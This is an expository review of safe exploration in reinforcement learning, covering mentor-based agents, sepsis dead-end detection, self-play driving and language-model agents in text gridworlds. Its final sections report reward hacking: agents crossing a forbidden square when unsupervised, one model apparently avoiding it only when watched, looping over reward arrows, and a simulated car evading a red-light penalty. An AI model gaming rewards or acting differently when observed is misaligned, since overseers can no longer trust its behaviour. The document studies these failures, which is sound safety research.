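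An agent that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds cannot, in general, avoid catastrophe. In the worst case it is nearly certain to cause one, even if the mentor never would. The positive result needs two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies that would be learnable if no mistake were catastrophic. The second, which the paper calls *local generalisation*, is that an action the mentor took in one state is nearly as safe in similar states. The agent then acts alone in states close to those it has asked about and asks for help in the rest.

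The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in a world with infinitely many states and no resets. Over $T$ steps, in a space of $n$ dimensions, both the number of questions and the total loss compared with the mentor grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives about 32,000 questions in one dimension, 100,000 in two and 530,000 in ten. A robot with ten joints would ask a question on about half of its steps. The guarantee on catastrophe also weakens as the number of dimensions grows. To halve the bound on the added risk, the agent needs a run 16 times longer in one dimension and about 4 million times longer in ten.

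The algorithm is not ready for practical use, according to the paper. It requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, and detecting unfamiliar states remains an open problem. If an unfamiliar state looked familiar, the agent would fail to ask for help.

### Value as a signal to ask

Ebtekar and Cohen use the agent's value estimate to decide when it should hand control to a mentor. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also believes a reward of $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is large, though it never receives one. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose. The mentor takes over when the best value the agent can expect drops to −1 or below.

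Suppose the agent expects a reward of 1 at every step unless a new situation turns out to be disastrous, in which case it expects $-L$ for ever. It hands over when the probability of disaster reaches

$$\frac{2}{L+1}$$

With $L = 999$, this is 0.2%. So the agent can be cautious about a failure it has never encountered, unlike an agent that averages over its own experience.

The mentors also take over at random times, so the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried. The paper proves that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the best mentor at almost all times. Its safety theorem covers events that a short program could recognise. If such an event has never happened before, the agent's own policy will not be the first to cause it. Mentors don't have to recognise every dangerous action, as long as they know a safe one.

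These guarantees apply to an idealised agent that no computer can run exactly, and they assume that its beliefs include the true environment. It also takes a long time for mentor takeovers to become rare. With the schedule in the main theorem and a discount factor of 0.99, random takeovers alone would leave a mentor in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, or about 19% with a discount factor of 0.9. This share eventually falls to zero.

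*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) studies a related arrangement in which the agent has no live mentor but can switch to a known safe policy partway through a run, and it bounds that agent's loss.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that cannot ask for help but can always do nothing, for a reward of zero. If it acts, its reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The reward for acting is positive in the most familiar situation and changes gradually as situations become less familiar. If that reward is 0.5 in the most familiar situation and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance from it, acting at a distance of 2 can lose at most 1.5. The agent can therefore learn from small losses in fairly familiar situations before it acts in less familiar ones.

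They prove that this kind of caution is necessary, since an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that if every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss shrinks to zero. Their algorithm guarantees this when situations come independently from a fixed distribution, although the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. Doing nothing also has to be safe, which it isn't for the car approaching the barrier.

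## Evidence from intensive care and driving

A careful agent has few failures to learn from, but hospital records can supply them. Intensive care units record the doses, blood pressure and laboratory results of patients who died as well as those who recovered, so a program can learn which states are dangerous without putting anyone at risk. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) did this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*.

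Earlier researchers had mostly tried to learn the best treatment for each patient. Fatemi and colleagues argue that hospital records can't support this, because doctors can't try every treatment on every kind of patient. They chose the easier goal of finding treatments to avoid. If a treatment has usually led to death in similar patients, a doctor can rule it out without knowing which alternative is best.

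### Two values for each treatment

In a medical dead end, the patient will die whatever the doctors do next. To find such states, Fatemi and colleagues defined two sets of rewards for the same records. The first gives −1 when the patient dies, the second gives 1 when the patient recovers, and both give 0 at every other step. Neither uses discounting.

Under the first set of rewards, a course of treatment has a return of −1 if it ends in death and 0 if it ends in recovery. A plan's average return is therefore the negative of its probability of death. Q-learning estimates the value of the best plan, which here is the one with the lowest chance of death. Let $Q_D(s,a)$ be the value of giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and the best possible care afterwards. Then $-Q_D(s,a)$ is the lowest possible chance of death after that treatment, and $1 + Q_D(s,a)$ is the highest possible chance of survival.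 In a dead end, $Q_D$ is −1 for every treatment.

With discounting, a state's value would no longer equal minus the probability of death. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and one step every four hours, certain death 24 hours away would have a value of −0.59, which would be misread as a 41% chance of survival.

By the same reasoning, the second value, $Q_R$, is the greatest possible chance of recovery. If both values were exact and every patient eventually either died or recovered, $Q_R$ would add no information. But networks that learn from limited data make errors, so Fatemi and colleagues use $Q_R$ to check the first value.

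They also prove that the least possible chance of death has three parts:

$$-Q_D(s,a) = F_D + P_D + M_D$$

$F_D$ is the chance that the patient dies before the next step, and $P_D$ is the chance that the treatment leads to a dead end. $M_D$ is the chance that the patient is still treatable at the next step but later dies despite the best care.

### The treatment rule

The rule that follows from these values limits how often a policy may choose a treatment:

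$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

In words, the probability of choosing a treatment should not exceed the best remaining hope of survival after it.

Suppose that, among 100 patients in the same state, a large dose of fluid kills 5 before the next step and leaves 25 in a dead end, where no treatment can save them. The other 70 are still treatable, but 7 of them will die even with the best care. The lowest possible chance of death after this dose is then 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.07 = 0.37, and the highest possible chance of survival is 63%. A policy may therefore choose this dose at most 63% of the time in that state.

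Fatemi and colleagues set out to guarantee a slightly weaker condition. If a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead end, for example, a policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time. That condition would allow the dose of fluid up to 70% of the time. The rule is stricter because it also counts the 7 later deaths, but it is much easier to apply because it doesn't require listing the dead ends first.

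The rule still allows a lot of poor treatment. If another dose offers a 95% chance of survival, a policy can obey the rule while giving that dose to only 40% of patients and the first dose to the other 60%. Even with perfect care afterwards, about 76% of its patients would survive, compared with 95% if everyone got the better dose. In a dead end, no policy can obey the rule, because the limit is zero for every option, including doing nothing. So the rule is useful for narrowing a doctor's options while the patient can still be saved.

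It also does not create a safety margin, because the value is calculated as if care after the current step will be faultless, just as Q-learning on the cliff calculates values as if the walker will never stumble. A patient who needs six perfect decisions in a row therefore gets as good a value as one who would recover under ordinary care.

### Red flags in the sepsis records

Fatemi and colleagues applied this to 19,611 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. Of these patients, 1,881 died. Each four-hour step had 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments, which combined one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One network summarised each patient's history as a state, and two more learned $Q_D$ and $Q_R$. They trained the networks on three quarters of the patients and tested them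 on 2,660 others who survived and 282 who died.

Deaths were rare in the data because each patient could die only once in many steps. Every training batch of 64 steps therefore included two from a separate store of last steps before death. This oversampling can make the estimated risk too high, as can Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer.

A treatment got a red flag when its estimated values fell below −0.25 for $Q_D$ and 0.75 for $Q_R$. A patient's state got one when the median estimates over all 25 treatments fell below the same thresholds. A red flag therefore marks an estimated risk of death of about a quarter or more, whereas death is certain in a dead end.

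Of the patients who died, 32.6% had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of the survivors. In the test set, these were about 92 patients who died and 13 who survived. Of those who died, 89.3% had no flag in the first eight hours after arriving. Two days before death, the method identified 2.7% of these patients as being in a dead end, with a false positive rate of 0.2%.

In the best-known result, more than 12% of the treatments that doctors gave these patients 24 hours before death had red flags, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that these treatments reduced the patients' chances of survival. A flag alone can't establish that, because it depends on the total risk after the treatment, not on how much risk the treatment added. If a patient already has at least a 30% chance of dying under the best care, every treatment should get a flag,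 including the best one.

Around the time a patient was first flagged, the treatment doctors chose had a clearly lower estimated value than the fifth safest of the 25 treatments, even for patients who survived. This suggests that doctors had better options, if the estimates for those options are accurate.

The paper's introduction also says that the values register deterioration 4 to 8 hours before observed clinical interventions, but the detailed results support a weaker claim. In 151 patients with long enough records around their first flag, the estimated values changed sharply 4 to 8 hours before that flag, at the same time as doctors greatly increased fluids and vasopressors. The flag therefore came one or two steps after the doctors had reacted. The network's input includes the latest treatment, so it may have learned partly from the doctors' reaction.

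### What hospital records cannot show

Sicker patients get different treatments, so a helpful treatment can look harmful. The following made-up numbers are for a drug that lowers the death rate in both severe and mild cases:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 36 of 90 died (40%) | 5 of 10 died (50%) |
| Mild cases | 1 of 10 died (10%) | 18 of 90 died (20%) |
| All cases | 37 of 100 died (37%) | 23 of 100 died (23%) |

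A program that can't tell severe cases from mild ones would learn that the drug kills. The 44 measurements make this mistake less likely, but a doctor may notice things they don't capture. Fatemi and colleagues point out that survivors and non-survivors had similar estimated values and SOFA scores, a standard measure of organ failure, before the first flag. They take this as evidence that the two groups were not inherently different. This is good evidence about the recorded measurements, but the groups may still have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

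Untried treatments cause a separate problem. If no doctor gave a high dose of vasopressors to patients in some state, the records contain no outcome for it, and the network's estimate has to come from other states. Fatemi and colleagues reduced the effect of extreme estimates by using medians and the fifth-best treatment. But during training, the update still used the treatment with the highest estimated value at the next step. They did not use a conservative offline method such as CQL, though they say one could replace theirs.

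The records also can't confirm that any particular patient was in a dead end. That would require knowing what every other sequence of treatments would have done, and each patient received only one. For patients who died, death was defined as the last recorded point, which could be when doctors disconnected life support or when the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors withdraw care because they expect a patient to die, the record can't show whether continued care would have worked.

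Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method at another hospital or ask clinicians to review its advice. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the method by using conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead of the average. The 2023 study also relies on past patients, with 6,188 records from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, so it has the same problems with unrecorded severity and untried treatments. A clinical trial could compare patients whose doctors saw the warnings with those whose doctors did not.

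### Copying and rewards at Waymo

Driving simulators avoid these problems and let researchers test cloned drivers and reward-trained drivers on the same roads. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports an early large comparison of this kind, made at the robotaxi company Waymo.

The researchers used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. In each scene, one car followed the learned policy while the others repeated their recorded movements. A separate model ranked the scenes by how likely Waymo's planner was to have a collision or a near miss. All the policies in the table below were trained on the riskiest tenth of the scenes. A failure is a scene in which the car following the learned policy hit something or left the road.

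| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Rewards only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning and rewards | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The second method, MGAIL, trains the driver to behave like the human drivers while it practises in the simulator, which reduces the compounding of small errors. The third, soft actor-critic, learns only from rewards. The fourth adds a cloning term to soft actor-critic, and it did best by a wide margin in the hardest scenes. Over all scenes, it did about as well as MGAIL, while soft actor-critic alone failed most often, despite driving a much shorter distance.

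These results do not show that a margin emerges from learning about crashes, because the designers wrote one into the reward. For collisions, the reward at each step was

$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d - 1,\; 0)$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle or other object. A driver that passes 40 centimetres from a parked car therefore gets −0.6 even if nothing happens. A similar term penalised driving within a metre of the road edge. Lu and colleagues also tried a simpler reward of −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and the drivers trained on it failed more often. That version would have been a fairer test of whether drivers learn to leave room by themselves, but the comparison covered only failures.

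The designers may have needed the distance terms because the drivers' discount factor, 0.92, gave little weight to penalties more than a short time away. If the driver acted 15 times a second, the rate of the recordings, a penalty two seconds away would count for only 8% of its full size. A penalty for being too close comes before the crash, so it is discounted less.

Lu and colleagues sorted failures by cause, 40 from the combined method and 40 from imitation with practice. Imitation clipped something at the side in 16 of its failures and left the road in 8, compared with 8 and 2 for the combined method. In one scene, the imitating driver hit a pedestrian who got out of a double-parked car, while the combined one had left enough room. But in 15 of the combined method's failures, another car hit it after it had departed from the recorded route, compared with 6 for imitation. The other cars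 could not react, so some of these crashes might not have happened on a real road.

### Learning to drive without human examples

In *self-play*, copies of the same policy drive all the cars, so the traffic improves along with the learner. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple used this method to train a driver on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, with no human driving data (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 vehicles on a map at once. The reward was based on reaching destinations, avoiding collisions, staying on the road and in lane, obeying red lights and driving smoothly, but it had no term that set a minimum distance from other cars.

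The team mapped the learned values by placing a car at many points on the road. Values were low where the car was taking a corner too fast or was about to hit another vehicle. The dangerous area also depended on the car's speed. Near a vehicle travelling at 36 km/h, the danger was in front of the vehicle for a stationary car and behind it for a much faster one. When the team put an obstruction 156 metres ahead, the values of the states leading to it fell and the car chose another route. Losses spread backward here as in the ledge example, but on a much larger scale. This also shows that the network responds to danger well before a crash, although a map of values doesn't measure the gaps that the car keeps in traffic.

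Two features of the training encouraged careful driving. Up to 5% of the cars sometimes couldn't see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked hard for no reason. The normal cars couldn't tell which cars had these faults. The program also discarded about 80% of its experience, keeping the steps whose outcomes differed most from its value estimates. Without this filter, rare dangerous moments would have had little influence on training, because most of the experience was ordinary driving in a straight line.

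The driver had 187 collisions in a test on 44,097 scenes from Waymo's recordings, a rate of 0.4%. The team judged that five of these were avoidable and the driver's fault. In the rest, the simulated traffic drove into the car or the scene started with two objects overlapping.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build on this with a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use the driver on real roads. Their better model collided in 2.2% of the Waymo scenes, about five times as often as Gigaflow's. It was roughly a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's model and had learned from 57 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500.

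Sisask and colleagues examined 56 of the car's failures. In 18%, the car drove too close to the road edge and hit it. In another 14%, it drove close to the edge, turned away too sharply and hit the edge with its rear. In 13%, it left too little room when passing another vehicle. Nearly half of the failures therefore involved too small a gap, although training penalized collisions with both the road edge and other vehicles.

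The penalties varied between cars, which lets the team compare drivers who had different reasons to be careful. Each car had a collision coefficient $C$ between 0 and 1, and a collision at speed $v$, in metres per second, gave a reward of

$$-C\,(1 + 0.1\,v)$$

A car with a collision penalty coefficient of 0.1 lost 0.25 in reward for a collision at 15 metres per second, the same amount it gained for reaching one waypoint. Cars with coefficients below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% if the penalty had made no difference. A separate coefficient set the penalty for hitting the road edge. Cars with very low values hit it more often, but raising the coefficient above 0.25 made no further difference. This fits the theorem that raising a penalty beyond a sufficient level doesn't change the best policy, although the theorem does not strictly apply in a noisy simulator.

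The car also learned to get around the red-light penalty. The penalty applied only when a car crossed a line painted across its own lane, so the car sometimes entered the junction through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. In 64 tests with a pedestrian walking over a crossing, the car stopped for the pedestrian in 14%, passed behind in 71% and drove in front in 15%. The car got no penalty for passing behind a pedestrian, however small the gap, as long as it didn't touch anyone.

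### Where the larger gaps came from

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison needed to answer the question of margins. The researchers tested several kinds of driver on the same nine-second Waymo scenes, with the other road users repeating their recorded movements. The self-play drivers received a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second. They trained on about 63 years of simulated driving.

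One version was trained by self-play alone. Another was also penalized for departing from a policy cloned from a small amount of human driving. SMART, the imitation method in the table, predicts movements much as a language model predicts words. It received further training to keep it close to the recordings in the simulator. A run counts as a success if the car reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

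| Driver | Human driving data | Collisions at fault | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 30 minutes | not reported | 37% |
| Cloning | 30 hours | not reported | 67% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 38% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 65% |
| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 97% |
| Self-play tied to a clone | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 97% |

Pure self-play succeeded far more often than any of the imitators, but it caused slightly more collisions than SMART with 52 days of data. Keeping it close to a clone that succeeded only 37% of the time cut its at-fault collisions by two thirds. The share of collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, also fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

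In Cornelisse and colleagues' videos, the driver trained by self-play on return alone is competent, but it goes fast and passes through narrow gaps. The driver tied to a clone of human driving follows at a greater distance, cuts in less and gives way at junctions. In this experiment, the larger gaps came from copying people. *SPACeR* (2025) similarly warns that drivers trained to maximise rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

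The reward helps explain this. Pure self-play took 38 steps on average to finish a run, and the version with the clone took 64. With a discount factor of 0.99, arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 is worth 0.53. If the slower route were perfectly safe, and a crash on the faster one came halfway and ended the run, the faster route would still have the higher expected return with a crash risk of up to about 10%, though it saves only 2.6 seconds. The agent's actual collision rate was much lower, presumably because driving fast in these scenes seldom required so much risk. But this reward would not make it give up much speed for a small reduction in risk.

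Self-play also gives the driver little reason to leave room for people. A copy of the driver reacts quickly and in familiar ways, so a gap that is large enough between two copies may be too small next to a human. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest blinding some of the cars during training, as Gigaflow did, to make the driver more cautious.

The benefit of the clone was less clear in difficult traffic. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the best versions tied to a clone caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of runs. The rate was 2.7% for SMART with 52 days of data and 4.9% for pure self-play trained on the full set of 50,000 scenes.

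### Fewer collisions or wider margins

A driver can have fewer collisions by reacting faster, without leaving more room. Suppose one car follows another at 20 metres per second, and both can brake equally hard. If the front car brakes to a stop, the one behind needs a gap equal to the distance it covers before its own brakes come on. That distance is 4 metres for a program that reacts in 0.2 seconds and 30 metres for a person who takes 1.5 seconds.

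Suppose the program follows at 10 metres and needs only 4, which leaves a margin of 6 metres, while the person follows at 25 metres and needs 30, which is 5 metres short. The program never hits the car in front and the person does, even though the program keeps the smaller gap. Measuring distance would therefore also be misleading unless the researchers knew how much distance each driver needed.

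The driving studies provide only indirect evidence on this. Lu and colleagues counted clipped objects, and Sisask and colleagues counted failures that involved too little room. Cornelisse and colleagues used a standard realism test that compares simulated and human driving, including distance to the nearest object. Pure self-play matched human distances poorly, and adding the clone improved the match. The score doesn't show whether the gaps were too small or too large, so the claim that they were too small rests on the videos.

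A better test would be to record each driver's gaps and then disturb its steering or delay its reactions after training, as Massiani and colleagues disturbed the pendulum and the hopper. If drivers with larger gaps then crashed less than equally skilled drivers with smaller ones, the larger gaps would have protected them.

### Why robotaxi crash statistics cannot settle it

Robotaxi crash records come from years of driving on public roads, but they reflect the whole vehicle rather than the learned planner alone. The sensors and perception software have to detect a pedestrian before the planner can avoid one. The vehicle may also use a detailed map, and the operator chooses where and when it drives. Lu and colleagues mention earlier systems in which a fallback layer of hand-written rules checks a learned planner's decisions. If such a car stays a metre away from cyclists, the distance could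 come from the rules, the human drivers it copied, a penalty for being too close, or learning about crashes.

Human crash rates also vary widely. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues quote an average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for drivers in the United States, but as many as one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. The second rate is more than 30 times the first, so how safe a robotaxi looks depends heavily on which drivers, roads and crashes the comparison includes. Gigaflow's driver covered over 3 million kilometres between incidents, but in a simulator, among copies of itself that the team had set to put safety first.

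Crash records also leave out most of what happens near a dangerous state. If a car passes a cyclist without hitting them, the trip counts as crash-free whether the gap was ten centimetres or two metres. To find out what the training contributed, engineers would have to change how the planner learned while keeping the sensors, maps, rules and routes the same, then compare the gaps as well as the crashes.

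## Tests of language-model agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible token. When the model works as an agent, some of its tokens form commands, such as one to delete a file, and it receives the results as more text.

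### Copying text and scoring attempts

Developers first train a model to predict a huge collection of text and then adjust it in a stage called post-training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they collect good answers and train the model to give a high probability to each token in them. This is cloning with tokens as actions, so the loss doesn't depend on what an answer leads to.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and a program or another model scores them. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same task and compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

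$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Every token in an attempt becomes more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO does not estimate the value of any state.

Training on a score for the whole attempt can teach an agent to guard against its own later mistakes. Suppose an agent has to tidy a folder, and one attempt in ten includes a command that deletes the wrong file. If the agent works on the original files, the mistake reduces its score from 1 to 0. If it made a copy first, it can recover the file and still score 1. Suppose a group of twenty attempts has ten that work on the originals, one of which fails, and ten that make a copy first, all of which succeed. Each success has an advantage $A_i$ (its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation) of 0.23, and the failure has −4.36. The advantages sum to −2.3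 for the attempts on the originals and +2.3 for those that made a copy, so training makes the agent less likely to work on the originals. This difference disappears if the score depends only on how tidy the folder looks, because deleting the wrong file then doesn't lower the score.

### Whose text the model learns from

The two methods also train the model in different states. Supervised fine-tuning uses text from people or other models, so the model never practises continuing from its own mistakes, and its errors can compound. Reinforcement learning uses text the model wrote itself. Nie (2026) argues in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* that this difference can matter as much as the form of the feedback.

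Nie compared the methods on a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, using school mathematics as the task and two other tests to check what the model forgot. A third method, *on-policy distillation*, works much like DAgger. The student begins an answer, and a teacher model shows how to continue from there.

| Training | Mathematics | TruthfulQA | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
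| Mild supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Heavy supervised fine-tuning | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Distillation from the heavily tuned model | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |

The student outperformed its damaged teacher on all three tests, presumably because it learned from the teacher without entering the bad states the teacher reached. But mild copying produced the best mathematics score and almost no forgetting, so copying is not harmful in itself. The experiment used one model and one training task, and it did not measure caution.

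*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reduces planning to finding a path through a network of points joined by one-way links. The model writes out the path point by point, and it reaches a dead end if it moves to a point from which the target is unreachable.

A theorem shows that supervised fine-tuning reproduces the frequencies in the training data. If 70 of 100 training paths to a target continue from the current point to A and 30 continue to B, the trained model chooses A 70% of the time and B 30%. It avoids dead ends in this case because all the training paths reach the target. If no training path to that target passes through the current point, the theorem does not constrain the model's choice, so it may enter a dead end.

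Policy-gradient training, with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 for any other, is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct paths. Its advantage is that the model can explore and find correct paths missing from the training examples. Wang and colleagues also prove that the model's preference for any step that breaks the rules or leads to a dead end keeps falling. On the training tasks, the chance of a wrong path shrinks to zero. The model therefore learns to avoid dead ends without stored values or negative rewards.

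The drawback is that the model's paths become less diverse during training, even after it gets every training task right. A penalty for departing from the original model preserves some variety but can lower accuracy. The loss of variety may also remove a reason for keeping a margin from fatal states, as fading exploration does for SARSA in the cliff-walking task. Q-learning preserves variety in this setting, but its values are biased unless it also gets rewards for individual steps. The experiments used a single-layer transformer, which is far simpler than any commercial model.

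Results like these are the basis for the popular slogan that reinforcement learning generalises while supervised learning memorises. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that the comparison has usually been unfair. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct solution per question did less well, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per question.

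Supervised fine-tuning on 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts matched it. Fine-tuning on the best mixture, with 90% of solutions from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model, generalised better than reinforcement learning.

Copying can generalise well if the examples are numerous and varied enough. But most of the best examples came from a model that had already learned from rewards. A clone could inherit that model's caution, just as a clone of a careful walker inherits the walker's distance from the edge. Copying failed attempts would be riskier in tasks with fatal actions than in mathematics, where a wrong solution may still contain useful steps. If an agent deletes a database at the end of a failed attempt, a clone trained to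 copy the whole attempt learns to delete it too.

### The gridworlds in text

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the AI Safety Gridworlds into text. At each step, the model was given a small map of letters and symbols and chose a move. The prompt listed the available actions but did not describe the goal, rewards or dangers. Four models played 100 episodes in each world without any training on it. Each episode lasted at most 50 steps, and the models had a memory of the last four steps.

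In some of these worlds, the agent's visible reward leaves out something the designer cares about, and a hidden score includes it. One such world, called the absent supervisor, has a short path to the goal that crosses a forbidden square. Crossing the square always lowers the hidden score, but it lowers the visible reward only in episodes where a supervisor is present.

| Model | Island | Whisky | Moved lava | Supervisor, visible | Supervisor, hidden |
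|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.7 | 43.8 | −34.9 | 14.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.0 | 47.9 | −34.1 | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.2 | 45.1 | −54.7 | 22.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 45.5 | 44.2 | −6.5 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Approximate maximum | 45 | 45 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All four models nearly solved the island world, where they had to reach a goal without stepping into the water, and the whisky world, where the original Q-learning agent drank the whisky. They had not learned this by falling in or getting drunk in the game. They may have learned caution from text about water and alcohol, or they may just have headed for the goal.

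A high score in the whisky world does not prove that a model avoided the whisky. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) uses the same world and gives a return of 44 for walking around the flask. If the rewards match, GPT-5-mini, which averaged 47.9, must have collected the whisky's bonus of 5 in at least some episodes.

The task was much harder when the lava was moved. In one episode, GPT-5-mini walked around the lava and reached the goal. In another, it was still under a lava square when it concluded that it was lined up with the gap, and it moved up into the lava. Çağatan and Zhao found that the models could tell which squares were lava, so the problem was working out their own position. An agent that often misjudges its position would benefit from staying farther from the lava.

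In the supervisor world, as Gallego describes it, the forbidden square carries a penalty of 30, the short path earns 47 before the penalty, and the safe detour earns 41. With a supervisor present half the time, an agent that always takes the short path averages 32 in visible reward and 17 in the hidden score, a gap of 15. The four models had gaps between 13.5 and 17.1, so they must have taken the short path in nearly every unsupervised episode.

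These untrained models probably just took the shortest route, since nothing in the prompt told them that the square was forbidden. Çağatan and Zhao describe this as gaming the reward, but the models also took the short path when the supervisor was there, which lowered their visible reward. An agent that exploited the supervisor's absence would take the detour when watched and average 44.

### What reinforcement learning changed

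Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of training by applying GRPO to four versions of Qwen2.5, an older open model, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four did badly in every world. Their visible rewards and hidden scores were about equally low at first, but training created a gap between them.

In the supervisor world, the smaller models' visible reward rose sharply while their hidden score stayed near zero. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached about 25 in visible reward and 10 in the hidden score. The largest model reached about 40 and 25, so its hidden score also improved a great deal but remained below its visible reward.

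Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to a failure of exploration. The models can read the map well enough to find the short path at once, and GRPO reinforces it before they try the detour. This explanation fits the smaller models better than the largest one. If the rewards are as Gallego describes, an agent that always takes the short path averages 32 in visible reward, so a model that averages 40 must often have taken the detour. An agent that takes the detour only when supervised would average 44 in visible reward and 29 in the hidden score, and the largest model's scores are close to these. That model had probably learned to avoid the forbidden square when crossing it would lower its reward.

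A similar gap appeared in a boat race, where the agent earns reward for crossing arrow squares in the right direction but the designer wants it to complete laps. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Their visible reward reached about 22, but their hidden score ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

The clearest success was in the moved-lava world, where models of every size learned to reach the goal, because touching the lava lowers the reward they were trained on.

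On the island, the smaller models learned to walk into the water. Each step gives a reward of −1, and both the water and the goal end the episode, so a model that drowned early collected fewer penalties than one that wandered for a long time. GRPO therefore reinforced the early deaths. The starving Crafter agent stepped into lava for much the same reason. One run of the largest model reached the goal almost perfectly, but the others did not, so size alone doesn't reliably solve the problem.

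Several standard remedies failed. Scoring individual steps rather than whole attempts made no difference, and neither did a longer memory. Prompting the model to explore delayed the same outcome but didn't prevent it. A small entropy bonus had no effect, and one ten times larger made the model write nonsense. Entropy regularisation gave Massiani and colleagues' agents a safety margin when applied to physical moves. In these tests it applied to tokens, so a model could vary its wording while still taking the same path.

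The trained models are small, and the untrained ones are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may read such maps without difficulty. Better map reading would not solve the supervisor problem, though, because training only on visible reward gives a model no information about the hidden score.

### Rules from one-bit warnings

Gallego gave two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, a little of that missing information. Each model planned a route, tried it and received one extra bit per step, marking the step as dangerous or not. After every three attempts, the model read the records and rewrote its own list of rules. Its parameters never changed, so the rules contained everything it had learned.

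The table gives Claude's median hidden scores after three rounds, over three runs:

| World | With warnings | Rewards only | Fixed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 43 | 35 | 38 |
| Off switch | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Absent supervisor | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Boat race | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Whisky | 44 | 44 | −4 |

In the box world, the quickest route pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. The visible reward does not penalize this. With warnings, the agent learned a rule about which direction to push from and took a slightly longer route. With rewards alone, it kept pushing the box into the corner. In the whisky world, rewards alone were enough, because the agent's return visibly fell when it lost control of its moves.

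Gallego reports that the agents discovered safe behaviour within one or two rounds (5 to 15 attempts). The same method worked in written scenarios, such as migrating a database, where neither model triggered any warnings by the second round. Results were less consistent in the supervisor world, where Gemini reached a hidden score of 41 in every run but Claude's scores ranged from 17 to 41.

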